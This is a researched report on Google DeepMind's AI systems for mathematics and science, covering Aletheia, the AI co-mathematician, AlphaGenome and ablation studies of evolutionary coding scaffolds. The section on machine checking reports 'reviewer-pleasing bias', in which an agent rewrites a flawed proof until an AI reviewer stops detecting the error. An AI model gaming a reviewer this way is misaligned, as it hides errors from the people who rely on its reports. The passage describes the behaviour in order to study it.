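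By then a Google score would have meant little, because the contest could no longer separate the best systems from each other. Two years earlier, DeepMind had needed two specialised systems, human translators and up to three days of computing to reach a silver-medal score. Now a social media company could get a perfect score with its smallest new model.

### Aletheia

DeepMind had already moved on to research problems. These are harder for a language model than contest problems, partly because they depend on a large specialist literature. A model's training data usually includes little of this literature, so the model tends to invent theorems and references.

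Its main system for this work is Aletheia, an agent that uses Deep Think. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, describe a cycle with three roles:

1. A generator writes a candidate solution.
2. A verifier reads it in ordinary language and looks for flaws. If it finds none, the solution becomes the final output.
3. If the flaws are small, a reviser corrects them and sends the solution back to the verifier. If they are serious, the generator starts again.

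Aletheia can also search the web, which reduces false citations, and it can report that it has failed. Reporting failure instead of always returning a proof saves mathematicians time, because finding the mistake in a wrong proof can take days.

The January 2026 version of Deep Think scored about 90 per cent on a test of Olympiad-level proofs graded by human experts, given enough computing time, and Aletheia scored slightly higher with less. On PhD-level exercises, Deep Think's best score was about 38 per cent and Aletheia's was about 46 per cent.

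*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents Aletheia's first research results. Aletheia produced a complete paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry, without human intervention. It produced another result, on bounds for systems of interacting particles, with mathematicians. Luong and Mirrokni rated both results at level 2, or publishable quality, on a scale of significance from 0 to 4. They claimed no results at level 3, a major advance, or level 4, a landmark breakthrough.

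Woodruff and colleagues had mathematicians and computer scientists direct the model more closely. In one case, Gemini disproved a 2015 conjecture that, in a certain kind of data stream, copying an item as it arrives is always worth less than moving the original. Experts had tried for a decade to prove the conjecture. Gemini's counterexample has only three items, so a person can work through it. In another case, Gemini found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, but its construction achieved only statistical consistency, and human readers had missed the difference.

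One technique was to ask the model for a proof or a refutation in the same prompt. When asked only for a proof, it tends to produce one even if the statement is false.

### The 700 Erdős problems

The largest test of Aletheia used problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of OpenAI case studies, counted 685 of the 1,105 problems as open in October 2025. A problem is listed as open if nobody has told the website of a solution, so some had already been solved in old papers. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of them.

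DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems that the site listed as open. Its verifier rejected most of the attempts, and human experts could grade 200 of the rest. Of these, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but useless, because they answered a trivial reading of the question that Erdős could not have intended. Eight of the remaining 13 already had solutions in the literature, so five were apparently new, as Jiang and colleagues also report.

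In their February summary, Luong and Mirrokni counted four open questions that Aletheia had solved by itself. They rated three at level 0, the bottom of their scale, and one, Erdős problem 1051, at level 1. Mathematicians later worked with the AI to generalise that result into a publishable paper.

Five out of 700 is a low yield, but nobody knows how many of the 700 were within reach. It is more informative that 137 of 200 answers approved by Aletheia's own verifier were wrong. On this evidence, a language model's approval helped decide which answers experts should read, but experts still needed to check them.

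### Ten problems from working mathematicians

First Proof avoided the risk that a solution already existed in forgotten literature. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their own research. They had proved all ten but had not published the proofs or put them online. Anyone could try the problems for a week before the mathematicians released their own solutions.

A majority of expert assessors accepted Aletheia's proofs of six of the ten problems in First Proof's first batch, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). An internal OpenAI model solved about five. These scores are not a sound basis for ranking the systems. The organisers set no rules for that round and did not grade it, as *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains. A difference of one problem in ten would mean little anyway. For the second batch, the organisers ran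 a formal benchmark and tested and graded four systems themselves.

Acceptance by "a majority" also means that mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is right. Aletheia's two answers to the seventh problem show how hard this can be to judge. One was valid. The other had a well-hidden fatal error about multiplicity in its first argument, and its second argument depended on the first. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used the flawed answer to test an AI checker that ran on GPT-5.4. The checker could be distracted by an unstated assumption that specialists take for granted, and by later errors that followed from the original one. The researchers therefore had to cut the text to the first argument and state the assumption before they could test whether the checker found the real mistake.

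### The AI co-mathematician

Most mathematicians spend their days reading, calculating and looking for the right question, rather than proving statements that somebody has handed to them, and they abandon most of what they start. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe a Gemini-based workbench they built for this wider job.

The user first discusses the problem with a project coordinator, an agent that asks questions and proposes goals for the user to approve. The project coordinator then sets up several parallel workstreams. Each has its own coordinator, which can send an agent to search the literature, write and run code, or ask Deep Think for a proof. The main output is a working paper, with margin notes that show where each claim came from.

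The designers did not trust the agents to judge when their own work was finished. A coding agent can't mark its program as complete until the tests pass and a reviewer agent approves it. A workstream's report is complete only when every AI reviewer accepts it. Otherwise, the system marks the work as unfinished, tells the user, and records the failed attempts so that nobody repeats them.

The topologist Marc Lackenby used the system on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open problems in group theory. Mathematicians often describe a group by a list of relations that its elements satisfy. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which each relation is essential, so that removing any one would make the group infinite. The system tried to prove this in one workstream and disprove it in another. It first produced a proof that a reviewer agent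 found to be faulty. Lackenby read it anyway, saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The completed proof shows that every finite group does have such a description.

It is hard to say who solved the problem, because the AI supplied the strategy and found the gap in its own argument, but Lackenby filled it. Someone who didn't know the field would have seen a failed proof and moved on. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some other users found the system less useful for their work.

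The co-mathematician also did well on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems with definite answers. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, without showing them to Google. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48, or 48 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on. It uses standard commercial models with no special training, so the scaffold must account for the improvement. Part of the gain came from extra computation, since the system could work on each problem for up to 48 hours with no limit on the text it generated, whereas Epoch's usual tests set one. The test marks only final answers, so it does not show whether the reasoning was sound.

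### Machine checking and expert reading

When DeepMind moved from AlphaProof to Deep Think, it gave up Lean's kernel, the program that checks formal proofs. A proof that Lean accepts is correct even if the system that wrote it is unreliable, but Deep Think writes its proofs in English, so they are only as trustworthy as the people or models that have read them.

In return, DeepMind got a system that could work on far more of mathematics. Lean can check an argument only if somebody has defined every object in it in Lean. Its library covers much of an undergraduate degree and a good deal of graduate material, but a research paper may rely on definitions that nobody has written in Lean. Deep Think can use those definitions anyway, as a human mathematician would.

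AI reviewers help with proofs in prose, but they can also lead to what Zheng and colleagues call reviewer-pleasing bias. An agent that can't repair a flawed argument may, over repeated rounds of review, rewrite it until the reviewer no longer detects the flaw. The argument is still wrong, and the error is now harder for people to find. Zheng and colleagues describe this as relatively rare, but the risk exists in any system that revises its work until a model accepts it, including Aletheia. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, about half of them unverified. According to Liu, it withdrew three for a sign error within days and revised fourteen others.

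Jiang and colleagues stress that, in a formal proof, the kernel establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are typed as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard question into an easy one, and Lean will accept a proof of the easy one. The 50 useless answers in the Erdős study had a similar problem. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that one version of the equations for fluid flow can break down. It provided about 230,000 lines of Lean, but critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

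A formal proof can also be nearly unreadable. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728 (2026)* is a readable account of the first Erdős problem that an AI solved by itself with no earlier solution on record. The original proof was in Lean, so there was little doubt that it was correct, but writing the account still meant working out the argument, with a lot of help from ChatGPT.

The obvious remedy is to use both kinds of proof, as several systems did in 2026. A general model writes an argument in prose, a model translates it into Lean, and the kernel checks the translation. DeepMind had already worked this way on Kakeya sets, with Deep Think and AlphaProof. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Deep Think wrote a proof of a result in plasma physics, and Anthropic's Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The mathematician in charge thought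 the initial proof was excellent but found Gemini not very useful after that. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) also combines informal reasoning with formal checking.

People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, but this is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

Not every new system goes this far. Some agents build a shared store of established facts while they work, and *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that two of these, Danus and Ansatz, add a fact once a language model has approved it. The co-mathematician's proofs were also entirely informal, though Zheng and colleagues suggested connecting it to AlphaProof, so that the specialised system from 2024 would check the general system's proofs.

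### Google beside the other laboratories

Google was among the leaders in February 2026, when Aletheia's results came out. Larger results followed, mostly from its competitors. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and many mathematicians thought the work good enough for a top journal. In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. In November Alpöge announced a Lean proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about the distribution of prime numbers.

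Liu's list of the year's most prominent results from May onwards includes none from Google. The list is a personal selection and leaves out AlphaEvolve's steady work, but several of the listed results would clearly belong at the levels that Luong and Mirrokni had left empty.

The competitors also relied on general models, so their success supports DeepMind's decision to move its mathematics to Gemini, even though Gemini was not the model that benefited most. But for their biggest results, they brought back the kind of checking that AlphaProof had used. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any group of referees could read, with a short explanatory note.

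## Which science systems are still specialised, and how does Gemini use them?

In mathematics, a general model took over most of the work that DeepMind's specialised systems used to do, but this has not happened in biology or weather forecasting. In May 2026, Kohli and Matias wrote that the next era of discovery would not come from narrow, specialised models. Google continued to release such models after that: a weather model in September, a DNA model in November and a model of human cells in December. Kohli is a corresponding author of the paper on the DNA model.

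### The models Google still builds

The table covers the main specialised models that DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs were developing in 2025 and 2026.

| Field | Input | Output | Latest release or step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation | A million letters of DNA and a type of cell | How the cell uses that DNA, and what a mutation would change | AlphaGenome 2, November 2026 |
| Weather | The recent state of the atmosphere and live satellite data | Hourly forecasts for the whole globe | WeatherNext 3, September 2026 |
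| Cell biology | A human cell and a possible treatment | The cell's predicted response | CellGemma, December 2026 |
| Satellite mapping | Satellite images, radar and other observations of the Earth | 64 numbers that summarise each 10-metre square of land in a given year | AlphaEarth Foundations, July 2025 |
| Nuclear fusion | Magnetic measurements from inside a reactor | Voltages for the coils that hold the plasma in place | Partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, October 2025 |
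| Drug design | A protein and a candidate drug | Their joint 3D structure and how tightly they bind | Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine, February 2026 |

According to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp and colleagues, 2026), earlier AI weather models made coarser forecasts than the best physics-based models and started only from an "analysis", a processed estimate of the current weather. They therefore missed the newest observations and inherited any errors in the estimate. The WeatherNext 3 model also uses the latest satellite data, so it can start a new forecast every hour. It learned from individual weather stations' readings too, and can predict temperature and humidity in places without a station.

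According to Google's developer documentation, WeatherNext 3's rainfall errors are, in the best case, 50 per cent lower than those of conventional forecasts. The model is also available inside Gemini, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). In August Google had made another WeatherNext model open source. Its cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

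CellGemma lets researchers screen drugs on a computer before trying them on cells. *New Google open model speeds cancer research* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a test on CAR T therapy, which directs a patient's immune cells against a marker on cancer cells. The therapy works well for some blood cancers, but many solid tumours show too little of the marker. DeepMind ran more than a million simulations, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs, to find ways to make tumour cells show more of one such marker, GPNMB. Laboratory tests of the predictions gave promising results.

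AlphaEarth Foundations is useful mainly as a starting point for other maps. A researcher who has labelled a few fields by crop can use its 64 numbers to find similar fields elsewhere.

The fusion controller shows that a narrow system can act directly on a machine. DeepMind trained it in a simulator, and in work published in 2022 it controlled the magnets of a real reactor in Lausanne. It could do nothing else, and it adjusted the magnets too quickly for a person to approve each change.

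Isomorphic Labs developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind in 2024. Isomorphic says its 2026 drug design engine more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how proteins and drugs fit together. The company has not released the engine, so outsiders can't check this claim as they could check AlphaFold 2.

### AlphaGenome

AlphaGenome is the best example of what a specialised model still offers. It deals with the roughly 98 per cent of human DNA that doesn't code for proteins. Much of this DNA helps control which genes a cell uses and when. These regions contain more than 98 per cent of the genetic differences observed between people, and it is usually hard to tell what any one difference does.

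*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose inputs are about a million letters of DNA and the species they come from, human or mouse. For human DNA it produces 5,930 "tracks", each a row of numbers along the DNA that predicts the result of a particular laboratory measurement in a particular kind of cell. One track might predict how much RNA a liver cell makes from each position, and another how tightly the cell has packed the DNA there.

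Earlier DNA models could handle long sequences or predict in fine detail, but not both. SpliceAI made a prediction for every letter but could process only about 10,000 letters. Borzoi could process several hundred thousand letters, but it averaged its predictions over blocks of 32. Long sequences matter because a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on can be far away from the gene. In 465 of 471 such pairs confirmed by experiments, the stretch and the gene were within a million letters of each other.

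AlphaGenome can take in a million letters of DNA and still make predictions for single letters because it works at several scales. Its first layers detect short patterns and compress the sequence. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then relates distant parts of the compressed sequence, and further layers expand the result back to single letters. The team split each million-letter sequence into chunks and spread them over eight linked chips so that it would fit in memory during training.

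The researchers first trained a set of "teacher" networks on real laboratory measurements, then trained one "student" network to reproduce the teachers' combined predictions, including for DNA with artificial mutations. To estimate a mutation's effect, the student predicts the tracks with and without it, and the software compares the two. This takes less than a second on one graphics processor (GPU).

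In some patients with a form of leukaemia, for example, there is a tiny insertion about 7,500 DNA letters away from the gene TAL1. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that the insertion makes the gene more active. Its predictions also indicated that the insertion probably does this by creating a new binding site for a protein that switches genes on.

AlphaGenome's most useful measured result is in predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. The team tested it on variants whose effects in human tissue were already known. When only predictions confident enough to be right 90 per cent of the time are kept, AlphaGenome covers 41 per cent of these variants and Borzoi covers 19 per cent. AlphaGenome was only about as good as Borzoi at telling the variant that causes a change from its harmless neighbours, but it did better than Borzoi when the researchers trained a second model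 on its scores.

Scientific American quoted David Kelley calling AlphaGenome "incremental but real progress". Kelley works at Calico, another Alphabet company, and had worked with the AlphaGenome team on an earlier model. The magazine also noted that AlphaGenome can miss real effects and was trained on data from only two species.

AlphaGenome performed poorly in one independent test. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* compared its predictions with an experiment on 166 variants, 29 of which had changed the activity of a piece of DNA. AlphaGenome predicted a large change of some kind for 18 of those 29, but also for 64 of the other 137. Its predictions about RNA separated the two groups barely better than chance. The experiment measured short pieces of DNA outside their normal place in the genome, whereas AlphaGenome learned from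 DNA in its normal place, which may explain part of the mismatch. The result still suggests that good average accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for any particular variant.

### From an atlas to AlphaGenome 2

In September 2026 DeepMind computed AlphaGenome's predictions in advance, as it had done with AlphaFold's. The human genome has about three billion letters, and each can change into three others, which makes about nine billion possible single-letter changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) presents predictions for all of them, in a dataset more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold database. It also gives each change a single score for its likely impact, so that a geneticist can sort through thousands of candidates quickly.

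Researchers at the Broad Institute used the score to study unexplained rare diseases. They found an overlooked variant in DNM1, a gene linked to a severe form of epilepsy, and experiments confirmed the predicted effect. At the University of Exeter, Gareth Hawkes used the atlas to group rare variants in data from 54,000 people, and found 22 per cent more links between non-coding DNA and protein levels in the body. Both were DeepMind partners. The model is not approved for diagnosing patients.

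AlphaGenome 2 followed on 11 November, in the same week as a new Gemini model for controlling robots (Dotson, 2026, *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*). It addresses the first version's trouble telling closely related kinds of cell apart. The user now specifies a tissue, cell type or cell state along with the DNA, and this choice influences the network's calculations from the earliest layers (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*). If the cell isn't in the catalogue, the model can work from a measurement of which genes the cell is using. The team trained this part on more than 100 million measurements of single human cells.

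AlphaGenome 2 found twice as many of the variants that change gene activity in particular cells, with the threshold set so that nine in ten of its picks were correct. The comparison included other groups' models that had been trained on the same datasets used for the test, which should have given those models an advantage.

### Why Gemini has not replaced them

The obvious reason these systems are still specialised is that their data isn't text. Gemini has learned from what people have written about genes and storms, but it can't learn from text what a particular mutation does in a particular cell if nobody has measured it. AlphaGenome learned directly from measurements.

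Some measurements can get around this barrier because they can be turned into text. Google's C2S-Scale, a 2025 model of cells, started as an ordinary language model from Gemma, the company's family of open models. Its input represents each cell as a "sentence" of gene names, with the most active first. This keeps the order of the genes but loses their exact activity levels.

Exact amounts matter in other fields. WeatherNext 3 must predict temperature, wind and rain for every hour and point on a grid of about 10 kilometres, and AlphaGenome must predict thousands of values along a million letters of DNA. A language model writes its output one small piece of text at a time, which is a slow and error-prone way to produce millions of numbers.

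Speed and cost also favour specialised models. At one second per variant, a single GPU would take about 285 years to process nine billion variants. A thousand GPUs would take between three and four months, which Google can afford. If a general model needed a minute of reasoning for each variant, the thousand GPUs would take about 17 years. According to Google Cloud slides (2026), the 2025 version of WeatherNext computed a 15-day global weather forecast in one minute on one chip.

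None of this proves that specialised models are more accurate, and direct comparisons are rare. In two of the better ones, both from mathematics, the general model did better. AlphaEvolve beat AlphaTensor on 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, and Deep Think outscored the two specialised Olympiad systems, though on a different year's problems. But mathematicians already write their work as text or code, so these results may not carry over to other sciences. Google does not seem to have published a test of Gemini on its own against AlphaGenome or WeatherNext, so nobody outside the company can tell how large any gap is.

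There is better evidence on the smaller question of whether a model should specialise *within* genetics. AlphaGenome predicts 11 kinds of measurement, and Avsec and colleagues compared it with rivals that predict only one. It matched or beat the best outside model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations. In one test of splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins RNA, a dedicated model called Pangolin did slightly better. Breadth evidently helps when all the data concerns the same DNA. These tests didn't measure whether adding the contents of the internet would also help.

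### Gemini as a user of specialised models

Google has a general model operate the specialised ones, as in Science Skills. The general model breaks a scientist's question into steps, chooses a tool for each, sends the tool its input in the right format and interprets the output. AlphaGenome Atlas, for example, is available as a "skill" in Google Antigravity, the company's platform for AI agents.

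This arrangement was still quite new in 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), Co-Scientist could search databases of proteins and drug-like molecules, but in May a few research partners were still testing its use of AlphaFold as a tool.

A search for new antibiotics in October shows how the work is divided. Its subject was antimicrobial peptides, short proteins that kill bacteria. Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, present the platform as a way to find and rank candidates in hours. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发* (2026), sets out who and what did each part:

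- The researcher chose the biological goal and controlled the strategy.
- The agent searched across databases, analysed structures and summarised the literature.
- ProtNLM, a specialised model, predicted what unstudied proteins do from their amino acid sequences.
- The AlphaFold database supplied protein structures, which the researcher and the agent could examine together in a 3D viewer.

The search found one new candidate, which the specialised tools predicted would work against bacteria that infect the lungs and airways. It was still in laboratory testing, so the time saved is clearer than the candidate's value. The next month, *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same platform to search for chemical compounds and propose new ring-shaped molecules.

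A specialised model is just as accurate when an agent calls it as when a biologist does. But the agent can introduce new errors by choosing the wrong tool, giving it an unsuitable input or reading too much into a weak prediction, and no equivalent of CASP measures how often that happens. Agents also make specialised biology models, some of which have hazards of their own, easier for non-specialists to use.

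### When a general model writes the narrow one

Gemini can also build a specialised tool instead of calling one. This is the purpose of Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which works alongside AlphaEvolve in Google's Computational Discovery tool. Scientists often have to write a program that fits some data, such as a model that forecasts an epidemic, but they may have time to try only a few designs.

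ERA uses much the same loop as AlphaEvolve, but it searches for a program that models data well, whereas AlphaEvolve is best known for finding mathematical objects and faster algorithms. Each program ERA tries builds on an earlier one, so the attempts form a tree. ERA mostly extends the branches with the best scores, but it also returns to less explored branches in case the best-scoring one stops improving.

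In the preprint of ERA's Nature paper, Google's researchers reported 14 programs that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States better than the official ensemble, which combines forecasts from many expert teams. Another 40 programs beat the best human-written methods for merging single-cell data from different laboratories on a public ranking. The COVID-19 comparison used past data. Forecasting a past period is easier than forecasting an epidemic as it unfolds, because researchers can keep trying until something works for the period they are studying.

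The finished program is narrow. It turns hospital counts into a forecast, it runs without Gemini, and an epidemiologist can read its code. AlphaFold took a team of experts years to build, but a general model may now be able to produce a modest narrow system in hours or days if the problem has data and a good way to score results. People who want narrow tools may increasingly get them this way.

### The automated laboratory

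In December 2025 DeepMind and the British government announced that the company would open an automated laboratory in the UK in 2026. It would focus on new materials, including superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. Gemini would direct robots that make and test hundreds of materials a day. By early December 2026 Google did not seem to have announced the laboratory's opening or published any results from it.

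A separate biology project at Google Research gives some idea of how such a laboratory might work. *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, published in October 2026, describes agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and use the results to design the next batch. The agents found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets.

*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes the software that connects the agents to a liquid-handling robot. It keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot's arm and the amount of liquid in each container. Before the robot moves, the software checks the plan against this copy for mistakes such as a collision or an attempt to draw liquid from an empty well. It also saves video and a log of each run.

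In one experiment, the agent looked for molecules that recognise myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. It picked one as an improvement, but a control test showed that the molecule didn't recognise the target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better. A system that only made predictions on a computer would not have found the mistake. Google calls the set-up a research prototype, and its scientists still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot.

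## How much of the success comes from the general model?

AlphaEvolve's discoveries depend on a model that proposes programs, a scaffold that runs and scores them, and people who turn a scientific question into something a program can score. The other Gemini-based systems depend on roughly the same things, although some also use a model to do the checking.

If the systems succeed mostly because of the scaffold and its evaluator, they are closer to narrow tools than their use of a general model suggests, and a weaker model might do nearly as well with less danger. If they succeed mostly because of the model, further progress in science will depend on building more capable general models.

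Researchers can investigate this by removing or replacing one part of the system and measuring how much worse it performs. An experiment that removes a part is called an ablation.

### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations of AlphaEvolve on two tasks: finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and packing spheres around a central one (the kissing number problem). In one ablation, they removed evolution, so the model always started from the original program and could not build on earlier successes. In another, they left background information about the problem out of the prompt.

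Three further tests, run only on the matrix task, each restricted one part of the system. The first stopped the model from writing extra instructions for itself. The second let it change only the part of the program that measures error, not the whole file. The third used a single small model instead of the usual mixture of a small model and a stronger one.

Every cut made the results worse, and Novikov and colleagues considered each loss significant. They ran each version three times and plotted an aggregate score against the computing budget, but did not quantify each part's effect. The score combines results for many matrix sizes, so the gap between two curves can't be converted into a number of multiplications saved. The curves support the claim that every part helps on these tasks, but they can't show how much any one part contributed to the 48-multiplication method.

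Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve performs better and better as its language model improves, but their test of a stronger model is especially limited because it compares only two set-ups on one task. Both set-ups used a language model, so the test doesn't show what a search without one would have found.

### Changing the model

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so other groups have written open copies that can run on almost any model. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these copies on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Seven involve packing circles or hexagons, or spreading points evenly. The other two are autocorrelation inequalities, which require finding a function with extreme properties.

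CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of the nine problems. Assumpção and colleagues tested it with two model setups on every problem. One was a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are newer than the Gemini models in the original AlphaEvolve. The other was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small programming model that anyone can download. The Gemini mixture matched or beat AlphaEvolve on all five problems, and Qwen did so on three of them.

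The budgets were small. The best runs cost between about $2 and $27 per problem with Qwen, and between about $17 and $77 with Gemini. The default was 250 rounds of evolution for Qwen and 200 for Gemini, but the best runs used anywhere from 100 to 900. On a problem with 26 circles, Qwen passed AlphaEvolve's score after roughly 900 model calls, which cost about $6. Gemini needed only about 400 calls, but they cost about $35.

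CodeEvolve's winning margins were tiny, which weakens the evidence that the model matters little. In the 26-circle problem, circles must fit inside a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586 and CodeEvolve 2.63598, an improvement of about 0.005 per cent. CodeEvolve lost by much more on one of the autocorrelation problems, scoring 0.881 to AlphaEvolve's 0.961 (higher is better).

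CodeEvolve also had the advantage of coming after AlphaEvolve. Its prompt for the 26-circle problem included AlphaEvolve's score as the benchmark to beat. Knowing what is possible can help a lot, as Georgiev and colleagues found when they gave AlphaEvolve a similar hint about Nikodym sets.

Assumpção and colleagues tried four more models on a version with 32 circles. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat AlphaEvolve's score without any changes to the prompts, and the small open model gpt-oss-20B did so with 50 extra rounds. All four reached the same score, 2.93957. This may be the best possible score, or close to it, in which case the problem is too easy to distinguish strong models from merely competent ones.

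The autocorrelation problems are more demanding, and a small model did well on them only after more training, which made it more specialised. Assumpção and colleagues also list the results of ThetaEvolve, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) while the model works on a problem. On the first inequality, where lower is better, ThetaEvolve reached 1.50313, just ahead of AlphaEvolve's 1.50316. CodeEvolve's best was 1.51343.

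### Changing the scaffold

The same researchers compared CodeEvolve with two other open scaffolds, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, using Qwen and matching budgets for all three. Their results for 32 circles make it possible to compare the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of changing the model:

| Scaffold | Model | Average score over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.532 |
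| OpenEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.849 |
| CodeEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.938 |
| CodeEvolve | gpt-oss-20B | 2.931 |
| CodeEvolve | GPT-4.1 | 2.937 |
| CodeEvolve | o4-mini | 2.938 |
| CodeEvolve | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.939 |

Changing the scaffold moved the average by about 0.4, while changing the model moved it by less than 0.01. CodeEvolve's own developers ran this comparison, on one fairly easy problem. Still, it shows that the scaffold can matter much more than the choice among several capable models.

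An elaborate scaffold may not always be worth having. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues had a language model write programs at random for nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. This matched AlphaEvolve on two problems, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. They suggested that some of the improvements credited to evolution may come from the people who formulated the problems in a way that made them easy to search.

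ShinkaEvolve is a fairly weak baseline, since it had the worst average of the three scaffolds on eight of the nine problems that Assumpção and colleagues tried. Random sampling also failed to match AlphaEvolve on seven problems. But the study shows why researchers need to compare a scaffold's results with those the same model gets from repeated attempts without the scaffold.

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) made this comparison for a scaffold based on the scientific method. For each attempt, the model had to write down a hypothesis, predict its score, write and test the code, and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a new way to look at the problem. The task was to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to.

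The scaffold looked successful at first, because its algorithm beat a standard tool called STREME. It scored 0.842, against 0.803 for STREME, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it ran 11 times as fast. Smith then tested ten versions of the scaffold, most with parts missing, on a smaller dataset. Each version had ten runs of 15 scored attempts, all using the model GLM-4.7. For comparison, Smith had the same model make many attempts with no memory of earlier ones, and calculated the expected best score from 15 of them.

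Fifteen fresh attempts could be expected to produce a score of about 0.846. The full scientific procedure averaged 0.803, although it processed seven to eight times as much text. A bare prompt containing little more than the problem, the scoring interface and the previous attempt scored highest, at 0.891. That lead disappeared on data that the search had not used, where the best programs from the full procedure, the fresh attempts and the bare prompt scored 0.877, 0.876 and 0.874, respectively.

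Smith concluded that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and remixing what the model learned in training. That conclusion is very broad for a study of one model and one task, and it is hard to reconcile with the research-level proofs that stronger models produced in 2026. The narrower result, that the procedure gave no improvement over repeated attempts in this test, is more convincing because Smith preregistered the ablation plan and expected the opposite.

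The result doesn't transfer directly to Co-Scientist, because Smith's model had an evaluator and Co-Scientist uses reviews and debates instead. But the model's predictions are a reason for caution about any system that relies on a model's judgement of its own ideas. In the versions that required predictions, the real score fell inside the predicted range only 32 to 61 per cent of the time, and most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic.

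### How much of a run is tuning?

A program's score can rise because the model introduced a new idea or because it just adjusted some numbers in an old one, and the score alone doesn't show which. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the programs themselves in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They recorded 121 runs of four open systems, using five models, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, with 100 rounds per run.

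A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and human checkers reviewed a sample of 200. The most common type was hyperparameter tuning, or changing settings such as the size of a search step. Edits that changed the program's structure or made it run faster were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often. Edits that brought in outside software seemed to help most, though this was the one type on which the model and the human checkers did not agree well.

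The systems also wasted a lot of effort. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines added were exact copies of lines that the same family of programs had deleted earlier, and this share grew during nearly every run. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was usually only about six steps from the starting one, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not contribute to it.

In another experiment, the researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, had a model identify the adjustable numbers, and used a conventional optimiser to tune them. With only 24 trials per program, the optimiser matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. In one of these cases, 100 rounds of evolution had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program produced a score of 0.886.

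In those runs, a conventional narrow technique could have replaced the general model in the later rounds. But the optimiser still needed a program worth tuning, and a language model had written it. The general model therefore contributed mainly the program's structure, which it often found well before the run ended.

The study did not include AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve may spend less of a run on simple tuning than the open systems did, because its search programs often make fine adjustments themselves.

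Pelleriti and colleagues also tried to reproduce 36 breakthroughs by giving a model the original prompt for each one ten times. The new programs almost never matched the original, but they typically reached about 76 per cent of its score. The scaffold had put earlier programs and their results into those prompts, so much of the information needed for each breakthrough was already in the prompt.

### When the model checks its own work

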